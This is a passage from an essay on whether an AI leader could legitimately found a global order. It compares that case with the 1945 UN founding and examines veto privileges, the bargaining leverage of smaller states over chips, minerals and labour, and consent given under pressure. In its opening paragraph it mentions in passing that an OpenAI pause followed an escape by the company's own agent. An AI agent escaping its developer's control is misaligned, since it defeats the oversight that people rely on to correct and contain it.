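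The sacrifice must also be real, which is a problem for the one-month pause proposed by Forethought. Forethought argues that the plan is feasible partly because the United States would keep its lead, and because any loss would be small and would come only out of enormous gains in wealth. That may well be the right way to persuade a government to pause, but a smaller sacrifice gives a weaker claim to privilege. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 may have involved a larger sacrifice, but it followed an escape by the company's own agent, and stopping work after an accident is mostly what a company already owes to others.

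### Past merit and permanent office

Hedley Bull, a scholar of international relations, argued in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that great powers are strong states that other states, and their own leaders and peoples, recognize as having special rights and duties. They are expected to adjust their policies to the job of managing international order. On this view, a great power's standing depends on its present conduct as well as its strength, so bad conduct can damage it. In a 1980 essay, Bull called the United States and the Soviet Union "the great irresponsibles" because he thought both had stopped behaving as the role required, but both kept their vetoes.

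*Special Responsibilities* (2012), by Mlada Bukovansky and five co-authors, treats such responsibilities as a way of handling global problems when states are equal in law but very unequal in power. States argue over who should bear them and on what grounds, and those who bear them must answer to others for their conduct. One of the book's cases is climate change. Under the 1992 climate convention, the rich industrial countries are supposed to take the lead, partly because they produced most of the past emissions. Having helped cause the problem gave them heavier duties but no veto over the solution. An AI leader that built a dangerous technology and profited from it looks at least as much like a large emitter as like a wartime ally.

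Past merit can justify things such as honours, repayment of costs, or a generous share of the benefits. But office gives its holder power over other people's future, so the holder must also remain fit for it. A surgeon who once saved a town should still stop operating if her hands begin to shake. The problem is worse when states hold the office, because they outlive the people who earned the merit. Nearly everyone who fought in the Second World War is now dead. China's seat now belongs to the side that defeated its wartime government in a civil war. Russia has the Soviet veto, while Ukraine and Belarus, whose sacrifices Molotov had cited at Yalta, kept ordinary seats. In 2022 Russia used that veto to block Security Council action on its invasion of Ukraine.

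The League of Nations had tried the same approach with less success. Its designers gave permanent Council seats to five victors of the First World War: the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan. The United States never took its seat. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, so two of the four states that took their seats had attacked fellow members within sixteen years of the League's founding.

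A defender of permanent seats could answer that founders will not join unless their privileges are safe from later majorities. That may be true, but it again justifies the privilege by the founders' indispensability, not their merit. If merit justified the privilege, a fixed term would be more fitting. States without the privilege would decide whether to renew it, and it would cover only decisions that the holder must carry out. The five permanent members would almost certainly have refused such terms in 1945, and they were strong enough to get better ones.

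## What smaller states could withhold

The five permanent members could insist on their own privileges, but they could not found the United Nations alone. They needed votes at the conference, ratifications after it, soldiers and bases, raw materials, customers for their exports, and enough members to make the organization more than a renamed wartime alliance. Smaller states supplied much of this, and some got something in return.

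### What the great powers needed in 1945

With about fifty delegations and a two-thirds rule, seventeen votes were enough to defeat any text at San Francisco, and the Latin American republics had twenty. The Charter also needed ratification by 24 of the 46 signatories that were not permanent members of the Security Council. The twenty republics could not have blocked ratification alone, but they could have with the five Arab states. According to the State Department's *Minutes of the Thirty-Third Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945), the Arab delegations offered the Latin Americans their five votes in a dispute over regional defence, and the Latin Americans declined.

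The great powers also needed places to fight from. Article 43 of the Charter calls for members to provide troops, assistance and "rights of passage". At the same American meeting, on 8 May, Assistant Secretary of War John McCloy recalled that the United States had depended on Brazil to get its forces to North Africa. General Stanley Embick added that the country could not have the bases it needed without hemispheric solidarity. Brazil had also sent about 25,000 soldiers to Italy.

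Some small economies had materials that large ones badly wanted. Bolivia became a vital source of tin after Japan took Malaya, and most of the uranium for the first atomic bombs came from the Belgian Congo, though Belgium, not the Congolese, decided who got it. Markets mattered too. Campbell (1973) argues in *Masquerade Peace* that Roosevelt's administration wanted the UN partly because the American economy depended on open markets abroad.

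Wide membership gave the United Nations a standing that a great-power alliance would have lacked. Had the United States formed the alliance with Britain and Russia that Connally threatened, the three powers could not have claimed to act for peace-loving states in general.

Most of this leverage was about to shrink. The war in Europe ended on 8 May, so bases in Brazil already mattered less than they had in 1942, and smaller states would lose the leverage of their conference votes once the conference closed.

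### How Latin America got Article 51

At the Inter-American Conference on Problems of War and Peace in March 1945, the American republics, including the United States, adopted *Inter-American Reciprocal Assistance and Solidarity (Act of Chapultepec)* (1945), which treated an attack on one of them as an attack on all. But the Dumbarton Oaks draft let regional groups use force only with the Security Council's permission, so a Soviet or British veto could have stopped the American republics from acting together.

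The quarrel began on 4 May, when the sponsoring powers agreed to exempt the Soviet Union's treaties against Germany from the Security Council's control. The Latin Americans were furious that their own regional system was not exempt. Alberto Lleras Camargo, Colombia's foreign minister, warned that both sides in any South American dispute would now look for a patron among the permanent members.

Stettinius at first told Pasvolsky to stand firm and rely on the great powers' unanimity to force the text through. He gave way because of the Senate. Nelson Rockefeller, the assistant secretary responsible for Latin America, told Senator Vandenberg over dinner how angry the delegates were. Vandenberg then wrote to Stettinius that the Senate might reject the whole Charter if it undermined the Monroe Doctrine, the long-standing American policy of keeping outside powers out of the Western Hemisphere.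 According to Campbell, Rockefeller assured Stettinius that he had not drafted the letter but did not mention the dinner.

On the morning of 8 May, the heads of eight Latin American delegations asked Stettinius to make sure that no single power outside the Americas could veto action under the Act. Their threat was rather vague. When Connally asked that afternoon whether they would oppose the organization altogether, Rockefeller replied that they had faith in Stettinius and mainly wanted to save the inter-American system. But another official had heard some of them say that the world organization was useless, and they had enough votes to make trouble over every article.

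The American delegation was divided. Stimson, the Secretary of War, wanted the United States to be free to act in the hemisphere without anyone's veto, while Pasvolsky feared that one regional exemption would lead to many. Dulles thought the problem was mostly theoretical because the Act only recommended a future treaty, which twenty-one republics would have to ratify. He put the chance that no conflict with the Charter would ever arise at 99 in 100. The State Department's *Minutes of the Thirty-Fifth Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945) record both his estimate and the solution that Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, proposed on 10 May. The Charter would state that nothing in it took away the right of self-defence, without exempting any region.

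Two days later the delegation argued over the wording. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, had been startled by the American idea that self-defence could extend beyond a country's territory. The Americans wanted to mention the Act of Chapultepec by name, partly because the Latin Americans would like it. According to the State Department's *Minutes of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945), Rockefeller reminded his colleagues that they were negotiating with twenty American republics as well as with the sponsoring powers. Virginia Gildersleeve, another delegate, pointed out that the United States could not have such an arrangement without letting the rest of the world have one too.

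American officials then met Latin American delegation heads on 14, 15 and 20 May. The State Department's *List of papers* notes that nobody dissented from the final drafts.

The result was Article 51, which preserves "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence" if an armed attack occurs, until the Security Council has done what is necessary to restore peace. States can act first and report afterwards, so a veto cannot stop them from starting to defend one another. The Latin Americans did not get everything they wanted, because the article does not name the Act of Chapultepec and regional groups still need the Council's permission under Article 53 for other kinds of enforcement.

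Venites (2022) argues that Latin American states traded their support at San Francisco for an American commitment to a new regional organization, which became the Organization of American States in 1948. By December 1945 the State Department had a text for a defence treaty that relied on Article 51.

This was a real success, but an unusually easy one. Many Americans already wanted what the Latin Americans were asking for, and the Latin Americans had an ally in the Senate, the one body whose support Stettinius had to keep. The United States gave up very little by agreeing. It later used Article 51 as the basis for NATO, and the Soviet Union used it for the Warsaw Pact.

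### Why the veto survived

The great powers opposed Australia's proposal to keep the veto out of conciliation. Under Evatt's amendment, no permanent member could have blocked the Council's attempts to settle a dispute peacefully. On 11 June, Evatt (1945), in *Evatt to Chifley*, told his government that many states opposed this part of the veto, but that changing the formula would take a two-thirds majority.

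Evatt's amendment fell well short of the two-thirds majority it needed. In a cable sent just after the vote, he reported ten in favour, twenty against, fifteen abstentions and five absent. New Zealand, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Cuba supported him. Belgium, Canada and India abstained, although they had declared support for his general position. Evatt called the result remarkable evidence that the conference agreed with him. He may have been right about what delegates thought, but even if all fifteen abstainers had voted with him, he would have had 25 of 45 votes, and he needed 30.

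The Latin American republics did not vote as a bloc this time. Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands cast three of the ten votes for the amendment, so at most seven of the twenty republics supported it. The republics had won their main point in May, and supporting the amendment meant opposing all the great powers at once, including the United States.

Fear of losing the Charter also did much to make smaller states accept the veto. *San Francisco Talks*, a press report from the conference, says that at least two of the five great-power delegations were spreading the word that Russia would not ratify the Charter if the small nations amended the veto. In May, the Latin Americans had known that they would still have the inter-American system if the talks failed, but countries such as Canada and Belgium had no comparable alternative. By James's account, the committee approved the voting formula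 by 30 votes to 2 on 20 June, ending the campaign to amend it. A New Zealand delegate later said that his country had accepted the Charter under pressure.

Smaller states did better on less important matters. Evatt (1945), in *Evatt to Makin*, counted 26 of Australia's 38 substantial amendments as adopted, adopted in principle or made unnecessary by other changes. The categories are generous, and Evatt was writing for the press. Still, the great powers evidently gave way fairly often when they had little at stake.

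### How much a leader will concede

A leader will concede no more for another party's cooperation than that cooperation is worth to the leader, and no more than the leader would have to give up to replace it.

Suppose cooperation is worth 100 to the leader, and the leader could get the same result without it at a cost of 60. Refusing a deal would leave the leader with 40, so it will concede up to 60 to get one. If AI cuts the replacement cost to 5, refusing would leave the leader with 95, so it will concede at most 5, even though the cooperation is still worth 100. If replacement would cost 150, the leader will concede at most 100, because it would rather go without than concede more.

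The smaller state also has a limit, because it won't accept less than it loses by cooperating. If it loses 20, the two sides can settle anywhere between 20 and 60 in the first case. In the second case, no settlement suits both sides, so the smaller state gets nothing.

Replacing what a smaller state withholds also takes time. If a leader spends 5 on a substitute but loses another 70 because building it takes two years, the total loss is 75. Smaller states therefore have more leverage when two leaders are closely matched and a delay would badly hurt either one.

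Competition between suppliers weakens each one's bargaining position. If three states sell the same material, the leader can replace any one of them by buying from the others, perhaps for 10. If all three refuse together, the leader might have to pay 60, but each state then has a reason to break the agreement and sell.

The numbers are illustrative, but the rule fits 1945. Nothing could replace Soviet membership, so the others conceded a great deal to secure it. The Latin Americans' votes were hard to replace before the conference ended, and they asked for little in return. Evatt's supporters asked for more than their votes were worth to Moscow or the American Senate.

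The atomic bomb made some soldiers less necessary, but it could not replace smaller states as suppliers of tin or buyers of exports. Advanced AI, especially with capable robots, might within a few years make many kinds of cooperation cheaper to replace.

### Labour and soldiers

The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so most of the world's workers live elsewhere. India's technology-services industry alone employs more than five million people, many of them working for American clients. The leverage these workers provide would probably disappear first. Amodei writes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He imagines a future AI workforce equivalent to 100 million geniuses, with ten million assigned to weapons research and another ten million to drone manufacture. If anything like that happens,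 an AI leader could replace most foreign office work as fast as it could install chips.

Physical work should take longer to replace, because someone has to build the robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024, of which China installed 295,000 and the United States about 34,000. On that measure, an American leader would start well behind its main rival. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought guess in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that fully automated factories might at first take about a year to double the number of robots, and then speed up. Doubling every year would give a leader 32 times as many robots after five years. The guess assumes that the factories can get their materials and parts, some of which other countries control.

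Smaller states could also withhold soldiers. South Korea has about 450,000 active troops, compared with about 1.3 million in the United States. Replacing them in a war on the Korean peninsula would be expensive for Washington. Drones already do some of the work of artillery and scouts, but armies still need people to hold ground. An automated army would reduce this need over years, depending on how quickly factories could supply it. It would also remove the risk that an ally's parliament refuses to send troops.

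Bases are harder to replace because some equipment, such as an Arctic radar, has to be in a particular place. The US Congressional Research Service counted at least 128 American overseas bases in at least 51 countries in 2024. Longer-range aircraft, satellites and submarines can replace some of them. A leader might also try to take a site instead of paying for it. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs against eight European countries that opposed his wish to acquire Greenland, where the United States already had a base, but he dropped the threat within days.

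### Chips and the machines that make them

Chipmaking is the clearest case of smaller economies holding something that AI leaders need. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. It sold 44 of them in 2024, at around $200 million each. Taiwan makes roughly nine tenths of the most advanced processors, nearly all of them at TSMC. In 2025, South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung had about four fifths of the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals used to print the finest patterns.

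Replacing any of these would currently take years. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, with its own engineers and extensive American support. ASML took about two decades to develop EUV. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not produced working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

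Advanced AI could shorten this by improving designs, running simulations and guiding technicians. But it would still need trial and error in real factories, where a batch of chips takes months to finish. Even a cut from ten years to three would leave a long delay in a close race.

The countries that hold these chokepoints cannot use them freely. American companies supply essential tools for the same factories, and ASML's subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for its machines. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence, so they could lose more than they gained by withholding chips from it. The United States has used the smaller states' leverage for its own purposes. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling any EUV machines to China.

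Smaller states can also trade away their leverage. In a January 2026 trade deal, Taiwan got lower American tariffs in return for its companies investing at least $250 billion in chipmaking and other technology in the United States. Each new chip factory in Arizona makes the United States less dependent on Taiwan.

Amodei's coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment among its members, which would bring in the states with something to withhold. The Netherlands or Japan might get good terms for joining, perhaps including votes. But once they had joined, the states outside would have little left to withhold.

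### Energy, sites and minerals

Energy gives most states little leverage over AI leaders, because so many can supply it. The leaders also host most of their own computing already. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, with 45% of that in the United States and 25% in China. The United Arab Emirates, which has cheap energy and money to invest, is building a campus planned for five gigawatts with American partners, but the Americans could put more data centres in Texas if they had to. They cannot get generating equipment as quickly. Three companies, one American, one German and one Japanese, make most of the world's large gas turbines, and customers wait years for delivery.

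Mineral supply is more concentrated. China refined about 91% of the world's rare earths in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, and produced about 99% of its primary gallium, according to the US Geological Survey. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mined roughly three quarters of the world's cobalt.

China used such a position in October 2025, when it announced controls on foreign products that contained even small amounts of its rare earths. Three weeks later it agreed to suspend the controls for a year. In return, the United States cut some tariffs and suspended a rule that extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has far less power than China, but it stopped cobalt exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas, and the price of cobalt more than doubled.

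AI can help find deposits, design substitutes and run refineries, but it cannot create cobalt deposits where none exist. Mines have taken about 16 years on average to go from discovery to first production. Much of that time goes on permits, finance and construction, which a determined government with robots could speed up. Refining should be faster to replace than mining. Stockpiles also weaken the threat to withhold materials that chipmakers use in small amounts, such as gallium, of which the world produces only several hundred tonnes a year.

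### Data, markets and approval

AI companies already have much of the data that smaller states might have withheld. They trained their models on the public web without asking governments, and nobody can take that text back. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that the stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, or word fragments, and that developers would use all of it some time between 2026 and 2032. The leverage of most data holders is probably modest and falling, because models increasingly learn from synthetic data and from problems whose answers a computer can check. This is likely true even of health services and manufacturers, whose unpublished records could otherwise become more valuable as public text runs out. The main exception is knowledge of how to make difficult things, such as the chipmaking knowledge that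 companies like TSMC guard closely.

Markets matter more for now. The United States and China produce about 44% of the world's output at market exchange rates, so more than half of potential customers' income is elsewhere. Anthropic said in 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of its Claude models came from outside the United States. AI companies need revenue to pay for chips and data centres, and the European Union can make its rules a condition of selling to about 450 million people.

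This leverage would weaken if a leader could produce nearly everything at home. Countries export largely to pay for imports, so one that needed few imports would need few foreign customers. Whole economies are a long way from that point, but a leading company could need few foreign customers much sooner if its government paid for its computing.

Approval is different, because no machine can produce another government's consent. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, has 134 members, five more than a two-thirds majority in the UN General Assembly. A leader that wanted the Assembly's approval would have to offer these countries something, but it might decide to do without. Although approval is hard to replace, smaller states can't get more in exchange for it than the leader thinks it is worth, whatever its moral weight.

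### Middle powers acting together

Recent proposals aim to keep smaller states from negotiating separately and getting little in return for their cooperation. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers must act together because "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu." On AI, he wanted Canada to work with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies.

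In *Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025), Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour and colleagues call the default strategy for a middle power a "vassal's wager". The middle power allies itself with a leader and hopes that, if the leader wins the race, it will respect its ally's sovereignty. In a companion piece, *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they propose a binding agreement that could begin without a superpower's cooperation. Members would restrict trade in AI-related goods with non-members, impose sanctions for attempts to build superintelligence, and treat such attempts as a threat that could justify self-defence. The disadvantages of staying outside would increase as the group grew, until the superpowers had a reason to join.

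The plan has the same logic and the same weakness as the case of the three suppliers. Its members would have to go without American chips, American protection or both long enough to change American policy. Without the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, the members would have little to withhold, and three of those four countries depend on the United States to deter an attack. The plan becomes more plausible if the leader starts to look dangerous to its allies, because they would then have more to lose by cooperating with it.

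*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Adrien Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that countries that cannot match the leaders alone pool their computing power, talent and money to build advanced AI together. They would then depend less on a leader and could more easily refuse its terms, though the leader would need them no more than before. The project would also be expensive, and the partners would still buy most of their chips from an American company.

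States without frontier AI could also say in advance which steps by a leader they would treat as a threat to their survival. If they waited for a crisis, the leader would have to guess which steps those were and might guess wrong. But they would need to be able to carry out any response they threatened, because a warning that nobody believed would only show the leader how little they could do.

Countries outside the first AGI project might get money more easily than votes. Forethought recommends that they receive major benefits from the project and credible assurances about their sovereignty, so that they have less reason to sabotage it, but it is reluctant to give authoritarian states much formal power. Money without votes would be a worse bargain than the seats and votes smaller states received in 1945, though it might make the people of these countries much richer.

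### How long the leverage might last

Smaller states will still have something to bargain with for some time. A leader that built its own lithography machines would still need memory chips, turbines and refined metals, each of which has its own suppliers, equipment and skilled workers. Even with a very capable AI, the leader would need factories and mines that do not yet exist to replace much of what it imports. While it built them, it would need the goodwill of the countries supplying it.

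Some smaller states can also inflict harm with nuclear weapons, though most have none. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea together had about 1,000 nuclear warheads at the start of 2025. Automation alone cannot make these weapons worthless, because their value does not depend on anyone needing their owners' exports. Like the leaders' nuclear weapons, they are better suited to resisting conquest than to winning votes in an organization.

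Most smaller states would have a better chance if they bargained early. If their cooperation will become much easier for a leader to replace each year, they should settle now and ask for something that will still be useful when their leverage has gone. The Latin American republics did this in 1945, perhaps without seeing it in these terms. Their votes were valuable for a few weeks, and they used them to get a right into the Charter, which is very hard to amend. An AI leader might later be strong enough to ignore a similar clause, but it would at least have to break a rule to do so.

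It is hard to say how long states will be able to bargain early. Nobody outside the Netherlands will probably be able to make a usable EUV machine until around 2030, or perhaps sooner if AI speeds up the engineering. The leverage India has from its software workers may disappear much sooner. States about to lose their leverage would therefore do well to bargain alongside states that will keep theirs, but states with lasting leverage have less reason to hurry and may prefer to make their own deals.

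## State consent and the power to compel

The founders of 1945 could not force a state to join the United Nations. Each government had to sign the Charter and then ratify it, confirming its acceptance through the procedure its constitution required. This consent gave the organization its legal authority, although many governments felt they had little choice and a large part of the world had no government of its own. An AI leader able to enforce its rules alone could collect as many signatures, but they would probably be weaker evidence of consent.

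### How the Charter came to bind

Article 110 of the United Nations Charter left ratification to each country's "constitutional processes". In the United States this meant a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2 on 28 July 1945, about a month after the signing. The Congressional Record (1945) lists William Langer of North Dakota and Henrik Shipstead of Minnesota as the two senators who voted against it. Of the five absent senators, four supported the Charter and one opposed it.

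Senator Langer complained that the Senate was voting while eleven million servicemen and women were away and nobody knew what they thought. He had also promised his voters never to send their sons to the battlefields of Europe, and he feared the Charter would commit the country to doing so. His complaint about the absent soldiers is not decisive, because legislators decide many things without asking the public again. Still, even in a democracy, 91 senators were deciding whether to consent on behalf of about 140 million people.

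The Charter took effect on 24 October, when exactly the required 24 of the 46 signatories without permanent seats had ratified it, according to United Nations treaty records. Three of the 24 (Ukraine, Byelorussia and Poland) were under Soviet control, and the Philippines was still an American possession. Other ratifications arrived over the following days, so without these four the Charter would have taken effect only slightly later. Australia, which had led the fight against the veto, ratified on 1 November, when it could only join on the agreed terms or stay out.

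A government that ratified the UN Charter accepted future decisions and amendments that it could not foresee. Both Security Council decisions and Charter amendments bind ordinary members, even those that opposed them. The League of Nations Council could generally only recommend action, and a state that rejected an amendment to the League's Covenant did not have to obey it, though it lost its membership. *Termination of Membership in the United Nations* (1960), an article in the University of Malaya Law Review, concludes that only the permanent members, protected by the veto, kept their legal equality.

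Because members were accepting so much in advance, it mattered whether they could leave. The League had allowed withdrawal on two years' notice, but the Charter does not mention withdrawal. Uruguay wanted to forbid it. Other delegates replied that their countries might not ratify a permanent commitment, and that ordinary members needed to be able to leave if an amendment went against them.

The committee left withdrawal out of the Charter and instead recorded an understanding, reprinted in the United Nations yearbook. Members had a duty to keep cooperating, but the organization would not compel a state to stay if it felt obliged to leave in exceptional circumstances. A state could leave if the UN failed to keep the peace, or kept it only at the expense of law and justice. It could also leave if it could not accept an amendment, or if the Assembly adopted an amendment that then failed to win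 ratification. A smaller state could therefore leave if a permanent member blocked a reform that most members wanted.

Only Indonesia has tried to leave the UN. It announced its withdrawal in January 1965, after its enemy Malaysia took a seat on the Security Council, and came back in September 1966. The UN treated the episode as a pause in cooperation and did not make Indonesia reapply. Indonesia gave up its seat and vote for 20 months but kept its territory, army and trade, so leaving was a real option, even if few states have wanted to use it.

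### Soldiers required a second agreement

Under Article 43, members would provide forces through later agreements, which each state would ratify separately. A government could therefore accept the Charter without yet committing any troops.

American senators cared a good deal about this. Dulles had testified that an agreement on troops would be a treaty requiring a two-thirds vote of the Senate. The day before the vote on the Charter, Truman sent a message from the Potsdam conference saying that he would ask Congress for "appropriate legislation". Senator Forrest Donnell of Missouri found three possible meanings in the message and announced that his vote for the Charter did not commit him to any of them. Alben Barkley, the majority leader, took it as an assurance that the president would not bypass Congress. The promise of a later decision on troops probably made it easier for doubtful senators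 to vote yes.

The second decision was never made, because the permanent members' military chiefs could not agree on the force in 1947. The United States estimated that the force needed 20 divisions, and the Soviet Union estimated 12. The Soviet Union also insisted that all five members contribute equally, while the others wanted each country to contribute according to what it had. The talks broke down in 1948, and the Council has had to rely on willing members since.

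In 1950 the Council recommended that members help South Korea, and sixteen of about sixty sent combat troops. In 1990 it authorized states cooperating with Kuwait to drive out the Iraqi army but did not order any state to join them. As James notes, UN troops have served mainly as peacekeepers for ceasefires the parties have accepted. They also usually need the host country's permission. When Egypt told the UN troops on its territory to leave in May 1967, they left, and war with Israel broke out within weeks.

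Members can also withhold money. By 1964 the Soviet Union and France were refusing to pay for peacekeeping operations they considered illegal. The Charter seemed to require that the Soviet Union lose its Assembly vote for falling so far behind on its payments, but the other members did not want to enforce this, and the Assembly went through almost a whole session without formal votes.

The UN's reliance on willing members has had terrible consequences, as in 1994, when governments were slow to send troops to Rwanda during a genocide. But it has also meant that nobody could use the UN to rule a large number of unwilling states, because other states would have had to supply the soldiers. An AI leader with an automated army could act without waiting for other states to send troops, but everyone else would lose this protection against being ruled by force.

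### People who had no say

The Charter begins "We the Peoples of the United Nations". South Africa's original draft of the Preamble used "The High Contracting Parties", the usual treaty term for governments, and the American delegation proposed the change. Because the Charter still had to be an agreement between governments, the drafters added a closing clause in which "our respective Governments" agree to it. The South African draft also expressed faith in fundamental human rights, although the government that supplied it denied the vote to nearly all of the country's Black majority.

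By the UN's count, about 750 million people, almost a third of the world's population, lived in territories that depended on colonial powers. The Charter created a trusteeship system to prepare such territories for self-government or independence. But James explains that the system covered only League mandates, territories taken from the enemy, and colonies that their rulers volunteered, and no colonial power volunteered any.

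India had its own seat at San Francisco, but when the conference opened, Jawaharlal Nehru, later its first prime minister, was in a British prison. His sister, Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, went there to argue that the official delegation did not represent Indians. The drafters knew that some participants were not, properly speaking, states. They defined the original members partly by their attendance at the conference, which the committee's report said would reassure these participants.

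Senator Joseph O'Mahoney of Wyoming praised the Charter as a document for all the inhabitants of the earth, resting on popular sovereignty. Langer predicted "the enslavement of millions of people from Poland to India, from Korea to Java". He was wrong that the Charter would enslave them, since the colonial powers already ruled most of these people, and the UN later helped to end colonial rule. But he recognized that popular sovereignty did not extend to them.

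Poland had fought from the first day of the war in Europe, but it was not represented at the San Francisco conference, which sent its sympathy to the Polish people. The government that later signed the UN Charter for Poland depended on Soviet support and rigged the 1947 election.

The invitation rules had kept out neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland, as well as the enemy states, which Article 107 left the victors free to deal with as they saw fit. Article 2(6) nevertheless made the organization responsible for ensuring that non-members followed its principles "so far as may be necessary" for peace. A treaty ordinarily creates no duties for a state that has not accepted it. The founders made an exception because a state outside the UN could still start a war.

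The UN order's claim to consent grew stronger over time. According to UN records, 144 of the 193 current members applied and joined after the founding. Most of the former colonies applied soon after independence. They had to accept the Charter as it stood, including the vetoes, and they badly wanted the recognition that membership gave them. Their applications are still better evidence of consent than a colonial government's signature in 1945.

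An AI-led founding by democracies would leave many more people out at the start. Forethought plays down the resulting loss of moral diversity. Going from one ruler to a government that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million. If the coalition already represents hundreds of millions, including all eight billion multiplies that number only by about another factor of ten. This is a good argument that avoiding dictatorship matters most, but Forethought treats representation as a way of collecting different moral views. An Indonesian outside the coalition has not agreed to anything just because a Canadian inside it shares her views.

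### Connally's ultimatum

Senator Connally gave the delegates a choice between accepting the veto and having no Charter, which is the most obvious reason to doubt the smaller states' consent. James quotes the political scientist Francis Wilcox, who used the phrase "shot-gun wedding" in 1946.

The philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion separated threats from offers by asking whether a proposal would leave someone worse off than they could otherwise expect. By that test, Connally was mostly bargaining hard. No state had a right to American membership, and the United States had stayed out of the League without wronging anyone. His talk of settling for an alliance with Britain and Russia was closer to a threat, because three great powers might have managed the world under fewer rules than the Charter set for them. But the three powers were already allies, and nobody at San Francisco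 was threatening to attack a country that voted no.

The smaller states disagreed about whether they had been pressured. New Zealand complained of pressure, but in a later UN debate several Spanish-speaking American countries resented the accusation that pressure had made them abstain on the veto. Both accounts may be honest, since New Zealand had no regional system to fall back on and had recently feared a Japanese invasion.

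### Promises made under fear

Consent can make an otherwise wrong action permissible. Walking into someone's house, for example, is trespassing unless they have agreed to it. The person who consents has to know roughly what they are agreeing to, be able to refuse, and have authority over the matter. A neighbour has no authority to invite guests into someone else's house, and the British-run government that signed the UN Charter for India lacked authority in much the same way.

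In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), David Hume questioned how often people can really refuse a government, and he attacked the idea that they accept one simply by continuing to live under it. He argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day cannot freely choose to leave. He compared this idea to claiming that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority by staying aboard, even though he would drown if he left. Hume still thought people owed obedience because society could not survive without government, but he thought consent had little to do with that duty.

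A worldwide AI order could be harder for a state to leave than the UN. A state that leaves the UN is still one state among others, with allies and an army. If an AI leader could monitor every large data centre and disable any that broke its rules, a state that renounced the treaty would still be subject to those rules.

Thomas Hobbes took the opposite view in *Leviathan* (1651), arguing that promises made out of fear can be binding. A captive who promises a ransom must pay it unless the law forbids such payments, and a weak prince who makes a bad peace with a stronger one out of fear must keep it unless a new and just cause of fear arises. Hobbes reasoned that people set up governments because they fear one another, or submit to a conqueror because they fear him, so if fear cancelled promises, no government would have authority. But he held that nobody can validly promise not to defend their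 own life, and that a prisoner kept in chains has promised nothing.

Hobbes's view that promises made out of fear are binding has some merit. If a losing side could never make a binding promise, the winner would have less reason to stop fighting. But his rule makes consent almost useless for judging a founder, because a sufficiently frightening founder would always obtain it.

Modern law is partly consistent with the view of Hobbes's opponents. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter's principles. A peace treaty imposed on an aggressor by lawful force can still be valid. Nineteen developing countries wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure too. Western governments objected that this would put too many treaties in doubt, and the conference instead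 adopted a separate declaration condemning such pressure.

Connally's ultimatum would therefore pass Article 52 easily, as would many kinds of pressure an AI leader might use. It could not lawfully obtain a treaty by threatening a drone attack, but it could refuse to share its AI with states that did not sign. If that AI were the only good defence against engineered diseases or cyberattacks, the refusal might frighten a government as much as the threat of a drone attack.

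It would also be hard to enforce Article 52 against such a leader. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. If a state disobeys a judgment, the Charter refers the matter to the Security Council. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution there calling on it to comply with a judgment Nicaragua had won against it. A ruling that a treaty was void could still give other states a reason not to help the leader enforce it, but that would matter only if the leader needed their help.

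In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane reject state consent as the test of whether an institution has the right to rule. They argue that state consent is not sufficient, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states may sign because they have no viable alternative. They also do not require every state to consent. Under their standard, an institution must have the continuing consent of democratic states, respect the most basic human rights, do better than the feasible alternatives, and give outsiders enough reliable information to judge it.

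A dictator's refusal would not make an AI-led order illegitimate by this standard. The founder would still have to let democracies change their minds and let outsiders check its claims about dangers that only its own systems may have detected. A founder with overwhelming power could choose to do both, but nobody could force it to do either.

### What a signature would still be worth

If a single AI leader could enforce its rules everywhere without help, and most governments signed its treaty anyway, their signatures could still matter as moral permission, as evidence that the terms were tolerable, or as a check on the leader.

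A government can freely consent to something that a stronger power could force on it, just as a person can freely lend a car to a neighbour who is strong enough to take it. But the government has to believe it can safely refuse, and governments facing an overwhelmingly powerful AI leader might not believe this even if the leader had never threatened them. The leader could reassure them by letting some states refuse and visibly leaving them alone. Consent would also have to come from governments with the authority to give it, and many still lack that authority.

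How much a state's signature reveals about the terms of membership depends on what would happen to the state if it did not sign. Suppose a government values staying outside at 50, on some scale of its own. If it signs, others can infer that it expects membership to be worth at least 50. But if the leader can make life outside so poor or dangerous that it is worth only 5, others can infer only that the government expects membership to be worth at least 5, even though the terms might be excellent.

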